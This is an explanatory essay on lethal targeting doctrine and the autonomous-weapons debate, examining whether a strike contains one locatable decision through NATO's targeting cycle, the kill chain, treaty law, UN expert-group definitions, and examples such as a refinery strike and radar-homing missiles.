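# Is there a single moment of decision in lethal targeting?

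## How a strike is decided, and what the debate assumes about it

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack and with what means. People who argue about autonomous weapons often speak of it as a single decision to use lethal force, and ask whether a human or a machine should make it. Some military lawyers, sociologists and philosophers of technology reply that an attack by a modern military results from a long process involving sensors, databases, software, staffs and commanders. The dispute is over whether that process contains a single moment at which someone, or something, decides.

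In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, the legal scholar Ekelhof (2018) uses a planned air strike on an oil refinery to show how much preparation one target can need. A hit at the wrong point may start a large fire, endanger the people nearby and wreck the plant for good. Analysts spend months studying how the adversary's fuel supply works and where it is weak. An alliance's political council approves fuel supplies as a kind of target. A board checks the refinery and puts it on a list. Specialists pick a weapon and an aim point and estimate how many civilians might die. A commander approves the list, and an air headquarters assigns an aircraft and a time. A pilot then flies to the refinery, confirms that it is the right one and releases the bomb.

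Several steps could count as the decision to strike. The pilot took the last step that a person could have refused to take. The commander's approval turned a proposal into an order. The analysts had already chosen this refinery over a pipeline or a depot, and no one would have been considering fuel targets without the council's approval.

### The targeting cycle

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides targeting into six phases, called the targeting cycle. Before the cycle starts, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, sets the campaign's aims and approves broad target sets, such as air defences or military supplies.

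1. *Commander's intent, objectives and targeting guidance.* The joint commander turns the political direction into military objectives and identifies the approved target sets that serve them.
2. *Target development.* Analysts study the adversary's systems to find individual targets, and a board with operations, intelligence and legal staff checks each one against the objectives and the law.
3. *Capabilities analysis.* Specialists match each target with a means of affecting it, lethal or not, and estimate the unintended harm.
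4. *Commander's decision, force planning and assignment.* The commander approves a list of targets in order of priority and assigns them to the air, land, maritime or other components of the force.
5. *Mission planning and force execution.* The components plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. *Assessment.* Staffs measure whether the action had the desired effect and recommend whether to act again.

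Much of the cycle consists of moving names from one list to another. It starts with target nomination, in which a nation or a component command proposes a person, object or place for approval, in this case the refinery. Once the board validates the refinery, it goes on the joint target list, but nobody has yet approved it for attack. It may also go on a restricted list, with conditions on when or how to strike it. Hospitals and other protected places belong on a no-strike list. Phase 4 produces the joint prioritized target list, which NATO defines as "a formal order to component commands to engage targets". An order to attack the refinery therefore exists before any pilot has a mission.

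The phases are numbered, but they don't run strictly in order. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), use nearly the same six phases and describe the cycle as iterative, with staffs working on several phases at once, going back when plans change, and using the results of one attack to plan another.

### The kill chain

Phase 5 contains a shorter sequence, the kill chain, in which force is released. In US doctrine its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO's version adds "exploit" before "assess", for any opportunity the attack creates.

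The steps are easiest to follow with a moving target, such as a truck-mounted missile launcher. A sensor picks up something that might matter (find). Staff point more sensors at it, identify it and locate it exactly (fix). They keep it in view (track). They then check the proposed attack against the law, the commander's restrictions and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire), choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage, and approve or refuse the attack (target). A crew receives the order and attacks while watching for any change on the ground (engage), and someone takes a first look at the result (assess). In the Joint Chiefs' scheme, the "fix" step produces positive identification and the "target" step produces the decision to engage, with tracking in between. The crew and the controlling headquarters must keep checking the identification until the attack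 is over.

NATO uses "final approval" both for the commander's consent to the prioritized list in phase 4 and for consent to the particular engagement in the "target" step of phase 5. If the term means the last human consent before force is released, only the second can qualify, and a pilot who is free to return without dropping the bomb may give final approval even later.

How much is left to decide during the kill chain depends on how the target entered it. Both doctrines distinguish deliberate from dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance, like the refinery, and either schedule for a set time or keep on call until someone locates them. Dynamic targeting covers targets that are found, or become urgent, during the current period of operations, usually the current 24 hours. Staff may already have known about the target but not selected it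 for that period, or it may be unexpected, like the launcher on its truck. For an unexpected target, staff have to compress the months of development and checking that the refinery went through. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same diligence in both kinds of targeting, but accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they attack it.

They write that for a planned target, the steps of the kill chain "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", though this sometimes leads to a change or cancellation. At the other extreme, a single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can go through the whole chain by itself, with much shorter coordination and approval.

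NATO exempts close combat from the targeting cycle and does not restrict the right of self-defence, so a soldier who returns fire is not "targeting" in the doctrinal sense.

### Weapons, software and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view because the US Defense Department, the Red Cross and many critics of such weapons agree on its substance, although some governments and scholars have wanted to define the term more narrowly. The definition is broad enough to include landmines and missile interceptors that armies have had for decades, and it does not require artificial intelligence. It also covers weapons that attack only objects and weapons that have an operator standing by to stop them.

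A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes targets or actions while a human formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s; newer ones learn from data how to recognise a tank in a video feed or rank courses of action for military staff. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, tells a fictional story about one. A phone enters a monitored area, and the software translates a message sent from it, matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and scores him seven out of ten for the likelihood that he belongs to the opposing army. That score meets the threshold, and an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. The analyst skips part of it and confirms the score, and the command signs off and sends a surveillance drone. The story involves no autonomous weapon, because the software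 does not attack anyone.

People usually sort these arrangements by the human's position relative to a "loop". A human is *in* the loop when the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target. A human is *on* the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person supervises and can override it. A human is *out* of the loop when nobody can intervene after activation. On the standard definition, both the supervised and the unsupervised weapon count as autonomous. The terms are used more in commentary than in regulation. Before the 2023 revision of the US directive on such weapons, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Defense Department policy.

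All three terms describe a person's position relative to a single loop, a cycle of sensing and attacking that corresponds to the kill chain in the doctrines. Ekelhof observes that the discussion of autonomous weapons concentrates on phase 5.

### Where the picture of one decision comes from

The oldest model is the trigger pull. A rifleman sees a figure, takes it for an enemy and fires within a few seconds, and the movement of his finger marks the moment of decision. For much of military history, targeting was more like this than like the refinery strike. Ekelhof describes this earlier targeting as mainly a tactical exercise on the battlefield, and tentatively dates its modern form from the arrival of air power in the First World War.

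John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described decision-making in combat as a cycle. In his scheme, a combatant observes, orients (makes sense of what he has observed), decides and acts, then starts again, and the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage. Writers on military software still use the cycle to describe where the software fits. Wood and colleagues place decision-support systems mainly in the observing and orienting stages, where they turn raw intelligence into a picture of the situation, and then just before the decision, where they rank the options for whoever decides. Boyd's later diagram added a path from orientation straight to action, for the things a trained fighter does without stopping to decide. Most people who invoke the cycle leave that path out.

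Robotics has its own scheme, "sense, think, act", in which sensors take readings, a program uses them to work out what to do, and motors do it. Anyone who describes a weapon this way will find it natural to treat autonomy as replacing the person in the middle stage with a program, while leaving the sensing and the shooting unchanged.

The rifleman, the fighter pilot and the robot each sense the target and fire the weapon themselves, and any judgment in between happens within that same person or machine. To apply this picture to the refinery strike, one has to say who or what plays that role.

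### Three claims in one premise

The single-decision premise is that identification and response come together in one decision that can be located, assigned to someone or something, and treated as settling the outcome. It contains three claims, and some can be true while others are false.

1. *The joining claim.* Identification and response are joined in one decision. Recognising the refinery as a target and choosing to bomb it are a single act, or belong to a single act of judgement.
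2. *The location claim.* That decision has a time and an owner. One can say when it happened and name the person or the machine that made it.
3. *The settlement claim.* The decision settles the outcome. Whatever came before only informed it, and whatever comes after only executes it.

The joining claim can hold even if analysts identified the refinery months earlier, as long as the person who orders the attack adopts their finding and takes responsibility for it as part of the order. The claim fails if one group determines what the object is, another decides what to do about it, and no one does both.

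Location is the least demanding of the three claims. An approval logged at five past two under a commander's name appears to satisfy it. The same approval may still not satisfy the settlement claim, if everything that mattered had already been fixed by then and the commander had no real occasion to choose differently. Settlement requires that the decision could really have gone either way with the same preparation behind it, and that nobody further down the line had anything important left to choose. The power to stop an attack is not enough for settlement, since bad weather or a broken fuel pump can also stop one.

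The two critiques disagree about location. On the process view, which comes mostly from people who study military practice, targeting consists of many decisions at several levels of command. Its supporters deny joining, because different people identify and respond at different stages. They also deny settlement, because earlier decisions narrow later ones and later ones can still change the result. They keep location, but apply it to each of several decisions. The council approved the target set on one date, the board validated the refinery at one meeting, the commander approved the list on one evening, and each of these decisions has someone who can answer for it.

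On the sociotechnical view, the decision also has no single location. Its proponents hold that the capacity to decide arises from the arrangement of people, devices, data and procedures, so no one element is the decider, an idea called distributed agency. They can accept that the commander approved the list at a certain hour, but they deny that the deciding took place in that act or any other single act in the sequence, because what the commander could see and choose already depended on the sensors, the categories in the database and how the staff presented the case.

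The difference affects how to secure meaningful human control, which is defined in various ways but demands that humans keep more than nominal control over the use of force. If there is a single moment of decision, the task is to keep a competent person in charge of it. On the process view, a person at the final step may control very little unless people also control the earlier steps. On the sociotechnical view, the whole arrangement needs examining, including parts that people wouldn't ordinarily call decisions, such as a database or a screen layout.

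## The case for locating one decision to use force

Governments and campaigners who want people to stay in control of weapons usually write as if one decision in an attack matters more than the rest. The main definitions of autonomous weapons show which decision they mean.

### How the definitions are worded

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The international lawyer Sari (2026) quotes the revised version in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive contains the standard definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". A semi-autonomous system should engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has already selected.

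Under the definition, the operator acts until activation and the weapon acts from then on. The definition also pairs "select" with "engage", so whatever selects the target also attacks it. This wording leaves out the months of analysis behind the refinery strike. That is reasonable in a definition meant for sorting weapons, but it encourages a question with only two possible answers: did the operator or the weapon select the target?

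The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, uses almost the same words and calls selecting and engaging targets "critical functions". According to Sari, the ICRC introduced the term in 2014 to distinguish functions that raise legal and ethical concerns from those that don't, such as navigation, flight control and self-diagnosis, which modern weapons also automate.

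In Geneva, a UN group of governmental experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* the following week. Lundgren and Wood quote the report as characterising a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result and without intervention by its operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record just before the adoption that the test is what a weapon can do, regardless of its design purpose or main function. Lundgren and Wood think this makes the characterisation too broad, because a weapon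 built only to shoot down objects can kill people when the debris falls on a town.

All three texts link their verbs with "and", but the UN group's first agreed conclusion, in 2019, referred to autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target". Sari notes that states which wanted "and" in 2025 cited this passage in support, although it uses "or". The choice of word bears on the joining claim because "and" describes a single system that both recognises and attacks a target. With "or", a system can count as autonomous if it only identifies targets and leaves the response to a person or another machine.

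### Demands for control over each attack

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), it demanded such control over "individual attacks". Each attack therefore needs its own human control, and a government can't meet the demand by showing that a minister approved the campaign or a general approved the target list. The demand does not specify when during an attack a person should exercise that control.

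The roboticist Noel Sharkey made the idea more precise in *Staying in the Loop* (2016), where he ranks human control over weapons in five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program picks the target, and the attack needs a person's approval.
4. A program picks the target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
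5. A program picks the target and attacks with no human involvement.

Sharkey treats level 1 as the standard. He would accept level 2 if the person really deliberates about each target on the list. He rejects level 3 because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. He rejects level 4 because its short time limit makes that bias worse and because silence counts as consent.

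The scale describes one choice and varies who makes it, so the refinery strike is hard to place on it. If the commander is the relevant person, the strike is at level 1, since he considered the refinery before ordering an attack. If the pilot is the relevant person, the strike resembles level 3, except that a staff rather than a program picked the target and he could only go ahead or refuse. Sharkey distrusts level 3 because a person may trust the program too readily. A pilot may trust the staff too readily as well, so the same objection would apply to a good deal of ordinary bombing by people.

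The physicist Mark Gubrud takes the clearest position on whose decision counts. He argues that the last human in the chain, the pilot in the refinery strike, should be the final decision point. His claim is about how armed forces *should* arrange things, so evidence that commanders and staffs now settle most strikes in advance does not refute it. He can accept that evidence and reply that the last person needs more information, more time and a real freedom to refuse. The single-decision premise is easier to defend as a proposal than as a description of what militaries already do, but its defenders then have to show that the arrangement is worth the resulting loss of speed and military effect.

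### Why the last moment matters

Death is irreversible, but most of the steps that lead to it in targeting can be reversed. Staff can take the refinery off a list, move the aim point or call the aircraft back. The moment before the bomb leaves the aircraft is the last at which anyone can correct earlier mistakes, so it makes sense to have good judgement available then. This is a reason to place a safeguard at that moment, but it doesn't show that the pilot chose the target.

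Facts also change between planning and impact. A board may validate the refinery in March, and by June the adversary may have abandoned it, or families may be sheltering in its offices. The doctrines allow for this by requiring crews to recheck a target before attacking.

Of the practical reasons for the premise, the hardest to rebut is that some relevant facts don't exist until just before the attack. A soldier who raises his hands to surrender gains protection from attack at that moment, and a child may walk into the blast area after staff have finished estimating civilian harm. More careful planning cannot help in these cases, so someone or something has to be watching late enough to notice and be able to stop the attack.

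How far the argument for final approval applies depends on the weapon. A pilot circling above a road may see a child there. A crew that fires a cruise missile at a distant building may give its last consent an hour before impact and see nothing afterwards. Final approval comes late in the process in both cases, but only the pilot can withhold it because a child has appeared.

A late veto is also comparatively easy to test and regulate. An inspector can ask who held it, what was on the screen, how many seconds the operator had and how often operators refuse. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed that states record each engagement, including what the operator saw and did, and seal the record with a cryptographic code so that inspectors could later detect any alteration. A comparable rule would be much harder to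 write for the months in which analysts form their view of an adversary's fuel supply. However, the step that is easiest to inspect may not be the one that contributed most to the strike.

The remaining reason is moral. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has judged that it is justified. He compares this with a court, where a defendant is entitled to a judge who can weigh the case. A machine that reached the same verdicts would not provide that. On this view, the people a weapon kills could be wronged even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, because nobody considered whether they should die. The legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) also argue that killing should rest on a human choice.

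The case for requiring a person to decide at the last moment depends on both Asaro's argument and the argument from changing facts. Changing facts are a reason for a late check, but a sensor could sometimes perform it, and in fog or at night it might do so better than a person. Someone who accepts only this argument could be content with a weapon that aborts when it detects a child. Asaro's argument supports requiring human judgement, but a commander who studied the case the evening before and signed the target list might already have supplied it.

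### "An attack", and those who plan or decide

The main treaty law on this is in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey are among the states that are not parties to it, but customary law also requires states to verify targets. Two of the Protocol's articles are relevant to whether there is a single decision, and they support different answers.

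Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Nominating the refinery, validating it and matching it with a bomb are not acts of violence, so they are not attacks. The precautions in Article 57 apply to attacks. This gives the premise some support, since the law frames its rules in terms of the violent act and treats earlier work as preparation for it.

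Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. This duty makes sense only if facts can come to light after the decision to attack and someone can still act on them. The clause doesn't identify that person. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty extends only to those with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, the duty in the refinery strike covers the pilot and whoever can reach him by radio, but not the analysts.

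The analysts and their colleagues fall under Article 57(2)(a), which sets out duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching an attack if that harm would be excessive. The quoted phrase is plural and covers planning as well as deciding. A weapons specialist who picks a bomb for the refinery in the third phase of the targeting cycle is helping to choose the means of attack, weeks before any pilot is involved. Switzerland at first accepted these duties only for commanders at battalion level or above, a reservation it later withdrew. It evidently read them as duties of command, not of the person who releases the weapon. Criminal law separately determines who goes to prison when several people have failed in such duties.

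The treaty's wording on the duty to cancel supports locating the decision with someone late in the process, but the duties to verify and to choose the means fall on several people at different stages. The treaty can't settle whether one decision to use force can be located, because it assigns responsibilities for a shared act without naming one person as responsible for it.

The protocol's definition of an attack as an act of violence also leaves the size of that act open. A single shot and a raid by thirty aircraft are both acts of violence. The United Kingdom and several other states declared on joining the protocol that they would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of isolated parts of it. An attack in this sense can include many releases of force. Autonomous weapons make the question urgent, because Article 36's demand for human control over each "individual attack"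 is strict only if little counts as one attack. Suppose an operator activates a weapon that destroys six vehicles over the next hour. If that is one attack, the operator may have exercised control over it without ever seeing any of the vehicles. If it is six attacks, nobody controlled any of them individually.

Sari divides the duty to verify into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and establishing which particular person or object it is. He argues that the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, so it remains open until someone or something has found that target. If an operator sends a weapon to look for enemy vehicles of a certain type, there is no particular vehicle to verify when he activates it, so he can't fully discharge the duty then, although the ICRC has suggested that he must. On Sari's view, the weighing of civilian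 harm must also wait, because it presupposes a verified military target.

This is good legal support for the view that something important happens late, but it doesn't show that a human has to do it. Sari then divides the four parts of the duty between operator and machine, and a searching weapon takes over the late part, the task of establishing which object this is.

### What it means to select a target

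All the definitions depend on the word "select", and neither governments nor lawyers agree on what it covers. Sari points out that selecting, in ordinary use, requires alternatives, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision for one over the others. The law sometimes uses the word this way. Under Article 57(3), an attacker who could gain a similar advantage from several military objectives must select the one that endangers civilians least. By then he knows they are all military objectives and only has to choose among them. The International Criminal Court also placed selection next to the decision to attack when it described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack".

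The ICRC defined selecting a target much more broadly in 2015, as searching for or detecting it, identifying it and tracking it. Most of that is sensing, which a weapon can do without making a choice. The United Kingdom used a narrower meaning in 2018. It distinguished detecting a target from selecting one and gave the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. In the British view, Phalanx detects targets that fit parameters set by its controller but does not select them by its own reasoning, even though it finds, tracks and destroys missiles with no operator input during the engagement.

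The UN group debated whether selecting a target includes identifying it. Its May 2025 draft used only "select and engage", and the chair explained that "select" covered both identification and selection. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will, describes this as one of the most debated issues of the group's week of meetings in September 2025. Many delegations preferred the shorter wording because it left fewer loopholes. Sari reports that others considered identification and selection separate phases of targeting, and argued that merging them would make autonomous weapons harder to distinguish from other weapons.

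The worry about loopholes was presumably that, if a weapon had to identify targets by itself to count as autonomous, a government could say its own staff did the identifying when they wrote the description of what the weapon should look for. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* restored "identify" and closed this gap with a clause under which a system still counts when a human operator sets the parameters of the target. The wording was still unsettled four days before the group adopted its report. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a paper of 31 August 2026 in which the chair offered further suggestions on that paragraph alone.

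"Identify" turns out to be no clearer. Sari finds five uses of it in the group's records:

- detecting that something is there
- confirming that it is the intended target
- matching it against a stored profile
- writing that profile before the weapon is deployed
- classifying the object in law as a military objective

People must write the profile in advance, but a weapon can do the matching. Sari concludes that even in an autonomous weapon, neither identification nor selection is fully automatic, and that a definition should focus on how the operator and the system divide the work.

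Lundgren and Wood reach a similar result by a different argument. They keep "identify, select, and engage" in their basic definition, but they want anyone who discusses a particular weapon to specify which steps of the kill chain it carries out by itself. A weapon that tracks a target found by a person worries them much less than one that finds a target for a person to track. They also insist that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in any sense that matters to ethics or law. If they are right, "human or machine?" is a badly framed question, because when an unsupervised weapon strikes, either the person who activated it made the decision, perhaps without knowing what it would hit, or nobody did.

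### A missile that homes on radar

An anti-radiation missile, such as the American HARM, follows an enemy radar's signals back to their source. A crew can fire it at one radar that staff have already found and approved. If the settings allow, the crew can instead send it towards an area where they expect enemy radars and let it attack whichever one transmits a matching signal. In the second case, whether the crew or the missile selects the target depends on what "select" means.

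| Meaning of "select" | Fired at one known radar | Sent to search an area |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a class of target | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Choosing a place to attack | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Choosing the particular object | People, before launch | The missile, in flight |
| Detecting and tracking the object | The missile, in flight | The missile, in flight |

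If selecting a target means choosing a class or a place, the missile never selects, so it is not an autonomous weapon however the crew uses it. If selecting means detecting and tracking, as in much of the ICRC's 2015 definition, the missile always selects. It selects in one launch and not the other only if selecting means choosing the particular object.

Experts disagree about which missiles count as autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood list anti-radiation missiles among the weapons that have met the standard definition for decades. Sari argues that a missile fired at a specific radar only refines its point of impact, because the crew has already chosen the target. If the crew widens the search to any radar of a certain type, he thinks the missile begins to resemble the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies to a set area, compares the signals it detects with a library of hostile ones and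 attacks a match without human approval. The United States told the UN group in 2025 that weapons that lock on after launch should stay outside its characterisation of autonomous weapons, because the operator generally expects them to find the target he has in mind.

The UN group's answer depends on who determined the target. Its draft of June 2026 excluded a system from the characterisation when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Before the adoption in September, the chair explained that a specific group is one those people have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. It is not enough for them to choose a class of targets and leave the system to determine what to attack within it. That test puts the missile fired at a known radar outside the characterisation and the one sent to search inside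 it. But the chair had also said that the deciding factor is capability, and a missile with both settings can search on every flight. He asked states to read the provisions together, and did not discuss a weapon that can be used either way.

Planners, as well as those who carry out the attack, may take a system outside the characterisation. A planner's choice of radar, made days earlier, can therefore have this effect, although the definitions seemed to leave that role to an operator at the end.

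The argument from changing facts depends on whether the crew can redirect or stop the missile in flight. If they cannot, and an ambulance stops beside the radar after launch, the people in it are in the same danger whether the crew or the missile's sensor selected that radar. The two launches differ in what people decided beforehand. In the attack on the known radar, someone examined that particular object and approved an attack on it, so one can sensibly say that a human decision joined identification and response shortly before launch. In the area search, people decided what kind of object to destroy and roughly where, but the missile's sensor determined which one, so no person ever considered that particular radar.

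## The case that targeting contains many decisions

In a planned campaign, unlike in the missile's area search, many people consider a refinery or a bridge before anyone chooses a weapon for it. Ekelhof starts from such cases and argues that armed forces select targets mainly in phase 2 of the targeting cycle, target development, when they may not have a weapon in mind. She therefore thinks a debate about whether weapons should select targets starts too late in the process, and would prefer a debate about autonomous targeting.

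### Ekelhof's fieldwork

Published doctrine describes how staffs should work. To find out how they work in practice, Ekelhof joined targeting courses, conferences and war games, observed simulations and exercises, and interviewed or spoke informally with more than fifty practitioners of several nationalities. They included intelligence officers, planners, commanders, legal advisers, operators, "targeteers" who develop targets and "weaponeers" who match weapons to them.

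Few civilians get this kind of access, and it came with conditions. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research, the defence ministry cleared the information for release, and the interviewees remain anonymous, so outsiders can check little of what they told her. Much of what she observed was training, where staff may follow procedure more closely than they would in a war.

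Ekelhof deals mainly with planned strikes by NATO countries, takes most of her examples from the United States, and leaves out Russia and China for lack of reliable sources. She also excludes self-defence, because a crew under attack doesn't go through an elaborate process before it fires. Her account of who decides therefore doesn't cover defensive systems such as Phalanx, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome, which are among the clearest examples of autonomous weapons in service.

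### From a category to a list

Phase 2 begins with a broad category, such as military supplies, and ends with named objects in order of priority. Ekelhof describes its five steps separately but warns that staff can't easily separate them in practice.

Analysts first treat the adversary's air defences or fuel supply as a system, work out how its parts depend on one another, and look for the parts whose loss would most advance the commander's objectives. An object may matter only because of what it is connected to. The analysts also recommend how to affect it, which need not involve bombing. One targeteer, discussing refineries, told Ekelhof that "you buy what you break". A non-lethal method might avoid that expense, although NATO has few specialists in such methods. The analysis can take many months, so it should ideally start in peacetime, but governments find it politically awkward to study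 a country they aren't fighting. If they do it anyway, analysts may pick out a refinery as a target before a war begins.

In the vetting step, staff check whether the intelligence is correct and whether the object still serves the adversary in the way analysts believed. This information goes out of date quickly. Insurgents may use a hospital as a command centre and then leave, and a week later local people may be moving back in.

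During validation, staff judge whether an attack would be lawful and useful, assuming the facts are right. They also ask whether the place is politically or culturally sensitive and what would happen if they left it alone, and they coordinate with other operations to avoid hitting their own side. This is harder in a coalition because each country has its own restrictions.

In Ekelhof's account, the air, land, maritime and special operations components then nominate validated targets for the joint target list. NATO's current doctrine puts nomination before validation.

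Prioritisation is the step at which one person visibly decides. A working group reviews the candidate targets several times and passes them to a board of the commander, legal, political and other advisers, and representatives of the components and member countries. The commander approves each target, rejects it or suspends it, for instance because there is too little intelligence. An approved target goes onto the joint prioritized target list with the proposed means, the component responsible and any limits on weapons to reduce civilian harm. Ekelhof, who worked from NATO's 2015 doctrine, treats this list as the product of phase 2, whereas the 2021 edition places it in phase 4.

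This approval is one decision among several, though someone who believes in a single decision could reply that it is *the* decision and that Ekelhof has only found it earlier than expected. The approval does come close to joining identification and response, since the commander hears what the target is and orders something done about it. But he chooses only among the candidates that reach the board, and may never hear of the depot the analysts passed over. His approval is also not final. According to Ekelhof, staff consider the risk to civilians in phases 1, 2, 3 and 5, and a new estimate in any of them can change the weapon or the timing, or stop the attack.

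### What intelligence staff contribute

Ekelhof reports an estimate that 85 to 90 per cent of targeting is intelligence work. She attributes it to "some", but the only source in her notes is a May 2017 interview with an intelligence operations specialist at the Pentagon. She does not vouch for the percentages and claims only that intelligence plays a vital, continuous and often decisive part in targeting.

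Her caution is justified, because the interviewee was describing their own branch and it isn't clear what the figure measures. If it measures hours of work, intelligence staff could do nearly all of the targeting work while others make most of the decisions.

In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Loren Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, identifies three points at which commanders rely on intelligence to stay within the law: when they determine whether something is a military objective, when they weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and when they choose precautions. The commander makes each judgement, but relies on other people's descriptions of the situation.

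If people select targets largely by sorting intelligence, software that is not a weapon can affect the selection. Ekelhof's main example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. At the time, each drone video feed required at least three people, and analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the footage. The project's first task was to have software pick out and label relevant activity. A program that chooses which footage an analyst sees, or labels a figure as a combatant, may influence the target list as much as automation close to the release of a weapon, and she thinks possibly more. People who discuss autonomous weapons tend to ignore such programs because they are not weapons.

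She also cites some evidence on outcomes, which interviews can't provide. Larry Lewis, of the Center for Naval Analyses, studied operational data on American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan. He concluded that reducing civilian casualties depends on the whole process of an engagement, including planning and training, not only on the aircraft.

### A night flight with GPS-guided bombs

Ekelhof uses an example to answer the objection that all of this is preparation and that the pilot decides. It appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a blog post that gives her own views, not the organisation's. In the example, an F-16 fighter sets out to bomb a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates. It is night, with thick cloud and heavy rain.

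Before take-off, the pilot studies a target package containing a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the exact point to hit and the weather forecast. According to the estimate, the risk to civilians is low if the crew follows certain precautions. The pilot then goes through the six steps of the kill chain.

| Step | What the pilot does | What the pilot relies on |
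|---|---|---|
| Find | Flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound | Coordinates that staff supplied before the flight |
| Fix | Typically does not confirm the target by sight | The identification and validation by headquarters staff, and the aircraft's systems |
| Track | Keeps flying towards the release area, since a compound doesn't move | The same coordinates |
| Target | Loads the coordinates and the angle and speed of impact, unless they are already loaded | The legal review, the harm estimate and the commander's approval |
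| Engage | Presses the release switch | A computer that suggests the moment, and a bomb that guides itself |
| Assess | Reports what the conditions allow, often only whether the bomb hit | Later intelligence from other sources |

The pilot probably never sees the compound or its surroundings, and so could not tell by looking if a family had moved in that afternoon. Staff settled the target, aim point, weapons and precautions before take-off, and the pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law during the flight. Where the risk to civilians is low, headquarters may also allow the pilot to strike without asking for approval in the air, so there may be no late check by anyone else. The pilot can still decline to release the bomb, but would have little reason to unless the aircraft developed a fault or someone called on the radio.

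This is awkward for those who want meaningful human control over each attack. Article 36 has said it isn't enough to have "a human simply pressing a 'fire' button in response to indications from a computer", without clear awareness of what is going on. The pilot comes close to that description on an ordinary mission, with an aircraft and a bomb that few people would call autonomous. Ekelhof's ICRC post also gives the opposite reading, that the pilot makes an informed choice because the briefing describes a known target and the weapon has a predictable effect. She thinks the question should be whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions, rather than whether one pilot makes an informed choice. She calls this "distributed control", spread over many individuals and sometimes technologies. In her account, the people at each stage still make their own decisions,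 but the anthropologist Lucy Suchman doubts that their part can be separated so cleanly from that of the machines.

The example is a composite from interviews, and it leaves the pilot very little to do because the target is fixed, the risk is low and cloud hides everything. On a clear day, with a moving vehicle and people nearby, a pilot would see far more and might have to judge whether to go on. Ekelhof accepts that the pilot's role in dynamic targeting can be very different, but the pilot doesn't always know more in those missions. The briefing may give only an area and a time, and instructions that arrive in flight can be so short that the pilot doesn't know what type of target it is. One ordinary case like the example is enough to show that a crewed strike doesn't need an informed decision at the end, but not how often strikes happen that way.

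### A point of no return

Roorda (2015), another writer on NATO's doctrine, keeps one decision at the centre of the process. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, he follows the six phases and argues that people exercise control in all of them. He points out that the law of war requires an attack to have lawful effects, but does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. People can ensure lawful effects by choosing where, when and against what they use the weapon.

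Roorda considers the central decision to be the one that lets the process go past the last moment when people can influence the direct violence. For a sniper, that moment is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes after launch, when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For an armed vehicle that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes when someone sends the vehicle out, perhaps long before it finds a tank.

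This supports the location claim, since the decision has a time and a person who answers for it, but not the joining claim, because whoever sends out the tank-hunting vehicle has not identified any tank. The cruise missile also raises a doubt about location, because the last chance to redirect it may pass while nobody is thinking about it. Roorda covers this case by counting a failure to act as well as an act, but he has then located something closer to a deadline than to a decision.

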